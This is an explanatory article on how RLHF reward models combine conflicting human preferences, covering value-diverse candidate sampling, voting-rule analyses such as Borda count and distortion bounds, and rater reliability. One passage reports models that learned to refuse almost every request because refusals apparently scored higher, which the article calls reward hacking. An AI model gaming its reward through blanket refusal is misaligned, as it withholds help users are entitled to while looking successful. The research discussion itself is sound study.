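*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply about how healing takes time. Suppose a developer recruits both groups in equal numbers, but the model writes only secular replies. The raters will choose between those replies for other reasons, such as warmth or clarity, and the dataset won't show that one group would have preferred a religious reply.

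The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more raters would not help. Suppose group $g$ scores a reply $y$ as $u(y)+w_g v(y)$. Here $u$ stands for qualities that everyone values, $v$ is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and $w_g$ is how much the group values religious content. The group's choice between two replies depends on

$$R_g(y_1)-R_g(y_2)=\left[u(y_1)-u(y_2)\right]+w_g\left[v(y_1)-v(y_2)\right]$$

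If both replies are secular, the last bracket is zero and $w_g$ drops out. If $w_g$ is 2 for religious raters and −2 for secular ones, 88% of religious raters and 12% of secular raters would choose a religious reply over an equally good secular one. Both groups would split 50–50 between two equally good secular replies, so no number of such comparisons would help estimate $w_g$.

### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

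To see whether real models have this problem, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first measured what people wanted. The pollster YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or advice on public speaking, and chose one of four short replies to each.

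For 70% of the requests, the replies differed along one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions). Of the four replies, two leaned towards opposite ends of the scale, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

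The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a choice at the opposite end as 0, then averaged each person's choices. These averages varied widely around the middle within every country but differed little between countries, perhaps because the requests were about everyday matters rather than politics. On these scales, recruiting people from more countries would add less variety than recruiting a broad range of people within each country.

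Next, 21 models answered the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o, as judge, compared each answer with the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Their scores matched only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers counted a person as matched if they scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. This measure favours the models in one way, because it includes people whose preferences were more secular or self-expressive than any model's answers.

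In another way, the 41% figure may be too harsh. The main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave participants two options of that kind. But random choice among the four replies would have given the default only 25%, so many people apparently liked it, whether for its values or because it was a better answer. Including these choices shifted the measured preferences towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values and the spread between traditional and secular-rational values remained balanced. The evidence that preferences vary is therefore stronger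 than the evidence for the exact figure.

The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

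### Asking one model for different answers

Raters choose among candidate responses, which developers usually produce by drawing several independent samples from one or more models. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, but varied wording does not guarantee varied values. Zhang and colleagues found that the range of values in the responses did not rise steadily with temperature. In one example, a user who was procrastinating asked for a chat, and all four of GPT-4o's samples began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

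Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set. The developer can do this with a simple prompt that asks one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", so that it can make each one differ from the others. In the procrastination example, one new reply suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down and enjoying a conversation.

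Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of requests for which at least one of four replies expressed a given value. Averaged across models, the prompt raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although it mentioned neither. It did not reduce coverage of secular-rational or self-expression values.

A rough calculation shows how inefficient independent sampling is here. If each reply has a chance $p$ of expressing traditional values, a set of $n$ replies contains at least one with probability

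$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With four replies, 15% coverage corresponds to a $p$ of about 4%. Reaching 60% coverage would take about 23 independent replies to every request, far more than a rater could reasonably compare. This assumes that $p$ is the same for every request. If a model almost never gives a traditional answer to some requests, even 23 replies would not be enough.

Retraining could narrow the choice further. Suppose most raters prefer secular replies and the reward model gives them a one-point lead. With a drift penalty of $\beta=1$, the best policy would then write religious replies about 1.5% of the time, down from 4%, and only 6% of the next round's sets of four would contain one. People who wanted religious replies would have fewer chances to choose them with each round. Fresh on-policy data keep the reward model up to date with the replies the system writes, but they cannot bring back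 kinds of replies it has stopped writing. Deliberately varied candidates can, though people must then rate some replies that the model would seldom produce by itself.

### What models learned from more varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training benefits from the wider choice. They used about 6,000 opening messages from PRISM with three sets of candidate replies: independent samples from Llama 3.3, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3. For each set, GPT-4o chose the reply that best expressed a target value. They trained models on these choices and used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' replies with those of the original models.

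The table shows how often the judge favoured Llama 3.3 70B after it was trained with direct preference optimization. A result of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Target value | Independent samples, one model | Original PRISM replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
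| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Replies from 21 models were hardly more useful for this purpose than replies from one, because the models leaned toward the same values. Varied candidates helped with all but one combination of value, model and training method. When the researchers only showed the smaller Llama model examples of replies with survival values, it did worse with the varied candidates than with the original PRISM replies. Gains for secular-rational values were modest, with fine-tuned models winning between 55% and 70% of comparisons.

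Similar candidates caused a different problem in reinforcement learning, where the judge rewarded a model for expressing the target value more strongly than a stored candidate did. When the target was traditional or survival values and the candidates were independent samples, models tended to start refusing requests. With a weak drift penalty, models trained against the original PRISM replies answered "no" to almost everything. This looks like reward hacking, since a refusal could apparently score higher than an ordinary reply without helping anyone. The researchers prevented it with a stronger penalty, often several times the one they used with varied candidates. That also limits how much a model can change, so it may explain part of the difference in results under reinforcement learning. The penalty does not affect the results in the table.

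No people took part in this training test, so it does not show that the resulting models served more people. The judge also made errors, with an accuracy of about 86% on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale across 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand. Zhang and colleagues reply that they used the same judge to label the data and to score the models, so the test still shows whether a model can learn a given set of preferences through training, even if the judge slightly misunderstands the values. This defends their claim about candidates well, but it is not evidence that users would be more satisfied.

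In PRISM-X, where real people judged the trained models, individual profiles added little beyond training on everyone's pooled ratings. This may be partly because the candidate replies were similar and each person gave few ratings. Comparing similar replies can teach a model tastes that most people share, such as a preference for a friendlier manner, but little about how people differ.

### Collecting Community Alignment

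Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The raters were 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, recruited separately from the 15,000 survey participants. They were told to rely only on their own opinions. In the first turn of each conversation, they chose among four replies written by Llama 3.3, of which three were deliberately varied and one was the default. In later turns, all four replies were deliberately varied. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing, and auditors can check these explanations.

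The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older collection of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

The researchers struggled to recruit a representative group, even with money and a clear plan. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could select a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. In the United States, 42% of all annotators had at least some graduate education, while only 8% had no education beyond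 secondary school.

Quality control caused part of the difficulty. Annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor's staff could audit them, and the task instructions were also in English. The vendor therefore screened out people who knew no English, even for comparisons in Hindi or Portuguese. A developer who wants both varied raters and explanations that staff can check may have to pay for auditors who read each language.

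### Serving different values over time

The two scales cover only part of what people disagree about. A preference for blunt or gentle advice, for example, may have little to do with either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker than their evidence against ordinary sampling. If a model cannot learn two of the best-known differences in human values from existing data, that is a serious failure, but learning those two would not guarantee that it can learn others. Many of the varied replies did express values outside the two scales, which is encouraging, but only experiments with other preferences could show whether models learn those too.

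Both projects also recorded immediate choices. In the YouGov survey, people judged replies to requests someone else had written, and might have chosen differently if they had needed the answer themselves. PRISM participants and Community Alignment annotators could write their own messages, but nobody asked them weeks later whether the replies had served them well. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may prefer things that aren't in their interest, such as a model that seems human. Even a more varied group of raters could all make the same short-sighted choice.

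Learning each group's values could also create echo chambers, in which a model keeps confirming what its users already believe. If a developer retrained each group's model on that group's ratings, the group's views and the model's replies could reinforce each other. Neither project tested this. A religious reply may serve a grieving believer well, but the definition that the researchers gave the judge also links survival values to an ethnocentric outlook and low trust and tolerance. A model that expresses those values more strongly is not obviously better for anyone, even the people who would choose its replies. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend steering models towards every preference, and they favour limits on personalisation, but they do not work out what those limits should be.

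In Community Alignment, ten or more annotators judged the same set of replies for each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on those prompts. The developer still has to decide what the model should write if, for example, a user is grieving and six annotators prefer a secular reply while four prefer a religious one.

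## How conflicting ratings are combined into one reward

Suppose six annotators prefer a secular reply and four prefer a religious one. If a developer pools their answers, the fitted reward model scores the secular reply about 0.4 points higher ($\log 1.5$). If the starting model writes each reply half the time, the best policy under a drift penalty of $\beta=1$ writes the secular reply 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. With $\beta=0.25$, it does so 84% of the time. A developer may well choose $\beta$ to keep training stable, without considering that it also affects how often believers get the reply they want.

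An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's ratings into one training target. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every method of learning from preferences contains one, whether or not its designers intended it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when raters really disagree, fitting a score to their ratings is a collective decision, not just a way to average out mistakes.

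### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule this is. They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rating but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model then ranks options by Borda count, a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. The Borda count of a reply $y$ is its average win rate:

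$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\left[P(y\succ y')\right]$$

$P(y\succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $D$ is the mix of replies the developer gives raters to compare.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either B or C by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, which gives B an average win rate of $(0.4+1)/2=0.7$, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward model scores B highest, about 0.3 points above A and 1.5 above C.

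| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair and even predicts that most raters prefer B to A. No set of three scores can reproduce these percentages. The best fit, which has the lowest loss, instead makes each reply's predicted average win rate equal its observed average. B's predicted win rates are 58% and 82%, which average to its observed 70%. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their observed averages.

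Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Half the raters valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. An option worth 0.9 on average has the same Borda count as one worth 0.4, because each wins half its comparisons. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

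The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every reply. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which can produce worse results than Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model adding up fixed features of a reply can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which Borda count never does. This happens when the parameters that best fit the other comparisons reverse this one.

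### How the losing reply affects the winner

Nobody ranks C first, yet C determines whether A or B wins. If raters compared only A and B, A would lead by 0.4 points. Let $c$ be the share of C among the replies put up for comparison, and count a reply's comparison with itself as a tie. Then

$$\text{Borda}(A)-\text{Borda}(B)=0.1-0.5c$$

and B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates.

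Retraining can therefore change the winner even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose the starting model writes each of the three replies equally often, and the developer trains it on the fitted scores with $\beta=1$. The new policy writes B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. If the developer collects comparisons between the new policy's replies and fits a new reward model to them, C's share is below a fifth and A comes first. Classical voting theory does not cover this case, because an election has a fixed list of candidates.

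Paraphrases have a similar effect. If the model writes C in many similar wordings, raters see more versions of C, and B's average improves. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, proved that ordinary reward models are sensitive to such near-duplicates. They propose weighting each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closest to it, so that a cluster of paraphrases together gets roughly the weight of one reply. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

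Data cleaning can also change the result. Many developers collect several answers for each pair of replies and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's answers as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks replies by the number of majority votes they win. In the example, A would return to first place.

### When each outcome seems right

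Whether A or B should win depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings do not record. The table gives two sets of invented scores for strength of feeling, from 0 to 10, that both fit the example.

| Reply | Mild majority: value to the 60% / the 40% | Average | Keen majority: value to the 60% / the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 0 | 6.0 | 10 / 8 | 9.2 |
| B | 9 / 10 | 9.4 | 1 / 10 | 4.6 |
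| C | 0 / 9 | 3.6 | 0 / 9 | 3.6 |

In the first case, the majority loses very little if B wins, and the minority avoids a reply it hates. In the second, most people lose nearly everything if B wins, and the rest gain only two points. If raters always pick the reply they value more, the comparisons are identical in both cases.

Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. That seems right for advice to a grieving stranger, because a badly judged reply could hurt them. It is less suitable for a satirical poem, which may need to offend some readers to work as satire. Halpern and colleagues cite the standard criticism that the rule systematically rewards blandness. Voters can also gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

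With only two options, Borda count is the same as majority vote and can ignore a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose one point from seeing the information and 20% each gain twenty, including it raises average welfare by 3.2 points. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would still score the Pell Grant information below other content.

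Ranking options by average welfare is not always safer, because a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. It often gives the same order as Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two orders match if the differences between raters amount to random noise that is independent and equally large for every option. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other content.

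### How much welfare comparisons can lose

No method can always rank options by average welfare from pooled comparisons. Social choice theorists measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average welfare they could have had.

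Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) derived bounds on the distortion of RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user gives every reply a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two replies by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a constant, $\eta$. The higher $\eta$ is, the more reliably users choose the reply they value more. (The paper calls this constant $\beta$, but here $\beta$ stands for the drift penalty.) The main bounds also assume unlimited comparisons and treat one prompt at a time.

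If each user supplies a single comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\delta(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Without a drift penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this. For large $\eta$, it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the minimum.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
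|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the result worse because people's inconsistency carries information about how strongly they feel. Someone who only slightly prefers a reply will choose it a little more than half the time, while someone who strongly prefers it will nearly always choose it. When everyone always chooses the reply they value more, slight and strong preferences look the same.

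The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which the comparisons contain no useful information. Take $\eta=5$, and suppose that 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The minority chooses the special reply 99% of the time and the majority rejects it 62% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons, as does every other reply. The special reply gives an average welfare of 0.2 and any other gives 0.08, but one comparison per user isn't enough to identify the special reply. When there are many replies, a method that guesses will nearly always choose wrongly and deliver only about 40% of the achievable welfare.

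### Does the drift penalty make RLHF much worse?

In practice, RLHF keeps the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues proved that under this constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and can be unbounded if the developer does not draw the two replies in each pair independently.

The proof uses three replies, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The starting model almost never produces $c$, but most of the comparisons involve it. The reward model can't fit all three pairs, so it predicts the frequent comparisons with $c$ well and wrongly scores $b$ above $a$, a pair that is rarely compared. The policy can't move far enough from the starting model to produce $c$ often, so it has to choose between $a$ and $b$. It chooses $b$, which a tiny minority loves, over $a$, which has a far higher average value.

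The example depends on a large difference between the replies that people compare and the replies that the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, took up this case, and Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps the scores. In what they consider a representative range of drift penalties, its distortion grows in proportion to

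$$\eta B$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. When the frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to $\eta$, so no method can do better except by a constant factor. The subtitle of the paper calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", and its lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

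The reply paper addresses the most alarming part of the original paper, because a developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons on replies from the model that training will start from. But "optimal" here means close to the best that any method can do with comparisons. At $\eta=5$, users may still get less than half the welfare they could have had. The result also implies a drawback to the deliberately varied candidates in Community Alignment, since they include replies that the model would rarely write unprompted. This drawback grows slowly because $B$ depends on the logarithm of how much more common a reply is among the candidates than in the starting model. A reply that is four times as common contributes 1.4 to $B$, and one that is a hundred times as common contributes 4.6.

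All of these bounds are theorems about worst cases, so they do not measure how much welfare real users lose. They also concern only average welfare, so a method with low distortion may still serve a small group very badly.

### Losses without disagreement, and asking for more

Comparisons can lead to lower welfare even when all raters agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat the questions a model receives as voters and its problem-solving strategies as candidates. Suppose a model cannot tell three types of maths problem apart and must use one strategy for all of them. The first strategy scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three types, and the second scores 0, 0 and 1. A third, slower and more careful strategy scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The careful strategy has the highest total, 2.6, but is not the best on any one type. Borda count ranks the first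 strategy highest, although its total is 2.

Zhao and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from comparisons shares this weakness with Borda count. For any such method, there is a case in which the best possible model outperforms the one it learns by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They suggest that this is one reason RLHF has been less successful at teaching models to reason, because raters tend to mark down answers that backtrack unnecessarily. They propose having people give numerical scores that reflect how good an outcome is.

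PRISM's sliders record such scores, although people use rating scales in very different ways. Another option is to ask each person for more than one comparison, which reveals which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. A developer could then choose which measure of welfare to maximise. For example, one reply might be worth 2 to everyone, and another worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but multiplying the two halves' values gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so a developer who wants to favour broad approval can use the product. The time a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

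### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply, and predicts comparisons with

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A large $\sigma$ suggests that raters disagree about the reply, or that some of them judged it by a different standard. The second version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both versions need only ordinary comparisons, without any record of who gave them, and a reward model with a slightly larger output.

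The method was tested on real ratings from HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied to each pair, so it had to combine the two. The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies rather than from hidden context. In the simpler version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings. It was only 53% for both together, which revealed the conflict between the criteria even though the ratings were not labeled by criterion.

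A developer can then train a policy to avoid replies that might score very badly. The researchers ranked each reply by the score it has a 1% chance of falling below, which is $\mu-2.33\sigma$ for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −0.33, and a reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 0.53, so the less controversial reply ranks higher. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, each paired with one safe reply and one harmful one.

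| Reward model | Ratings used | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

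Both models that learned a spread preferred harmful replies more often than the standard model until the researchers switched to the cautious score. With that score, the better of the two preferred harmful replies about half as often as the standard model, but lost two percentage points in helpfulness. These figures are for reward models choosing between stored replies, not for a chatbot trained on the scores.

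The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions. Caution is a natural response when one set is about preventing harm, but it is harder to justify when people just want different things. Scores for a religious reply to a grieving user would vary widely, so a cautious policy would avoid it even with users who would have found it comforting.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from the principle that society should do as well as possible for whoever does worst. It fits a separate reward function $R_g$ for each group $g$ and then trains one policy for everybody:

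$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_g(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

$D$ here is the collection of prompts, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose that 60% of users prefer secular replies, 40% prefer religious ones, and the two groups score three possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Secular group | Religious group | Average over all users | Lower of the two scores |
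|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Religious | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Maximising the average selects the secular reply. Without a drift penalty, the max-min rule selects the neutral one, which lowers the average score by 0.6 points but raises the religious group's score from 3 to 6.

This calculation requires scores that are comparable between groups, which Bradley-Terry scores are not. Adding four points to all of the religious group's scores changes none of the predicted choices, but it raises the secular reply's lower score to 7 while the neutral reply's stays at 6, so the secular reply wins. A developer therefore has to set a common scale some other way, such as by setting the starting model's average score to zero for every group. Any choice of scale involves a judgment about which group is worse off.

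Someone also has to define the groups, and a minority that the developer did not identify gets no protection. A group of ten people with unusual tastes could determine the policy for millions. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### Separate models for clusters of people

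A developer can also avoid a single compromise by training a model for each group of people with similar tastes. The software can find the groups itself. It assigns each rater $i$ to the reward model $k$ that best predicts her choices,

$$f(i)=\arg\max_{k}\sum_{j}\log P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of rater } i)$$

and fits each reward model to the raters assigned to it. In the A, B and C example, the 60% would get a model that writes A and the 40% one that writes B, so everyone would get their first choice.

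Training a separate reward model for each cluster of raters has produced small gains on real ratings. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 21 workers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, learned a profile of 16 numbers for each worker, and divided the workers into two clusters. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, while the two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

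An improvement of about one percentage point is weak evidence, since Shashidhar and colleagues give no margins of error and call the work preliminary. All three models did little better than chance, so they had learned little about what makes a good summary. Clustering might help more or less with a better model. People may also disagree less about summaries than about religion or politics. In PRISM-X, individual profiles likewise added little.

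Dividing the raters into clusters leaves less data for each model, and the developer has to work out which cluster a new user belongs to. The clusters also reflect what raters wanted when they gave their ratings, which may have changed since, perhaps because the system influenced them. Personalisation estimates a separate reward function for each user. Each person gives too few ratings to train a whole model, so these methods usually learn a few shared components and estimate how much weight each person gives them.

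Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models without using clusters. The models' combined rankings match the population's preferences, so if 40% of raters prefer B to A, models with 40% of the total weight score B higher. A chatbot could then show several replies side by side, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random each time. Random choice preserves variety across users, but any one user may get a reply they don't want.

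### Choosing a policy by playing it against others

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three replies, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To predict these choices, a reward model would have to score A 0.69 points ($\log 2$) above B, B the same amount above C, and C the same amount above A, which is impossible. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting model gives all three replies the same score and so predicts an even split on each pair.

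Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse. A crude model treats many replies as identical and misses differences that people care about. A more detailed model can tell the replies apart, but this exposes more circular preferences that no set of scores can fit. On simulated data and three real preference datasets, including one about sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

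Nash learning from human feedback dispenses with scores. It uses a model that takes two replies and predicts which one people would prefer, and it looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

$P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers a reply from $\pi$ to a reply from $\pi'$. Since $\pi'$ could be a copy of $\pi$, no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, and the best policy guarantees exactly 50%. In the circular example, the best policy writes each reply a third of the time. Any policy that favoured A would lose to one that always wrote C. An ordinary reward model gives all three replies the same score, so training against it would leave the starting model's mix unchanged, even if it was 90% A.

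The method reaches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, $\delta(\eta)$. Gölz and colleagues proved that this also holds with a drift penalty, for any starting model and any mix of comparisons. The proof is short. The selected policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average welfare, so its own welfare cannot be much lower. Adding exact copies of a reply does not change the result, but adding near-copies can.

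Like any rule based on majorities, however, Nash learning can leave a minority with nothing. Its worst-case guarantee is better than the ordinary reward model's, but it can still give a worse result for some populations. In the first example, where 60% rank A first and 40% rank it last, Nash learning always selects A if there is no drift penalty. When the majority's preference is mild, that yields an average of 6.0, while the ordinary reward model's choice of B yields 9.4.

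Nash learning is also harder to carry out. With a short list of replies, a standard optimisation program can find the exact solution. A language model can write far too many replies for that, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the policy trains against earlier versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues list several later training methods built on this idea. The welfare guarantee applies to the exact solution, so users benefit only if self-play comes close to it.

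## Unreliable and hostile raters in a crowd

The methods for combining ratings assume that each rater reports their preferences sincerely and with reasonable care. In a large crowd, some people click carelessly or misunderstand the task, and a few want the system to behave badly. Developers want to give these people's ratings less weight, but usually have no correct answers to check the ratings against.

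### Four trainers of unequal skill

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents with four simulated trainers. Each trainer judged single actions as right or wrong, and the four were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agents also received the ordinary reward from their environment, and the trainers' verdicts adjusted the policy directly, without a reward model. If an agent knew the reliability $p_l$ of each trainer $l$, it would choose actions by

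$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_R(a\mid s)\prod_l\left(\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)^{\Delta_l(s,a)}$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy learned from the ordinary reward, and $\Delta_l(s,a)$ is how many more times the trainer has called the action right than wrong. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each verdict has the weight

$$w_l=\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}$$

A trainer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets 0. A trainer who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the agent treats that trainer's approval as evidence against an action.

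Suppose that three trainers, who make independent errors and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, compare two clips, and the first disagrees with the other two. The first trainer's weight of 2.2 exceeds the others' combined weight of 0.8, and the odds that the first is right are $9/(1.5\times1.5)$, or 4 to 1. Over all comparisons, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time, whereas the weighted vote always follows the best trainer and is right 90% of the time.

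Since the agent does not know how reliable each trainer is, it estimates this as it learns. It starts with its own policy's estimate of which actions are best, scores each trainer by how well their feedback matches that estimate, uses the scores to revise it, and repeats until the results settle. Erskine and colleagues tested this in a small game modelled on Pac-Man, with trainers who were right 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the time. Agents that always assumed 80% did poorly when that was wrong, while agents that estimated the figure did well in all four cases, though not as well as agents that knew the true figure.

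The agents also asked for feedback on the actions they were least sure of. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an agent that received no feedback kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the healthy range 61% of the time during training. Feedback on randomly chosen actions raised this to 80%, and feedback on uncertain actions raised it to 89%. The three methods ranked the same for a virtual child and a virtual adolescent. In the Taxi game, where many routes lead to success, choosing which actions to ask about made almost no difference. These comparisons show that feedback and well-chosen questions can help, but only the Pac-Man test isolated the effect of estimating raters' reliability.

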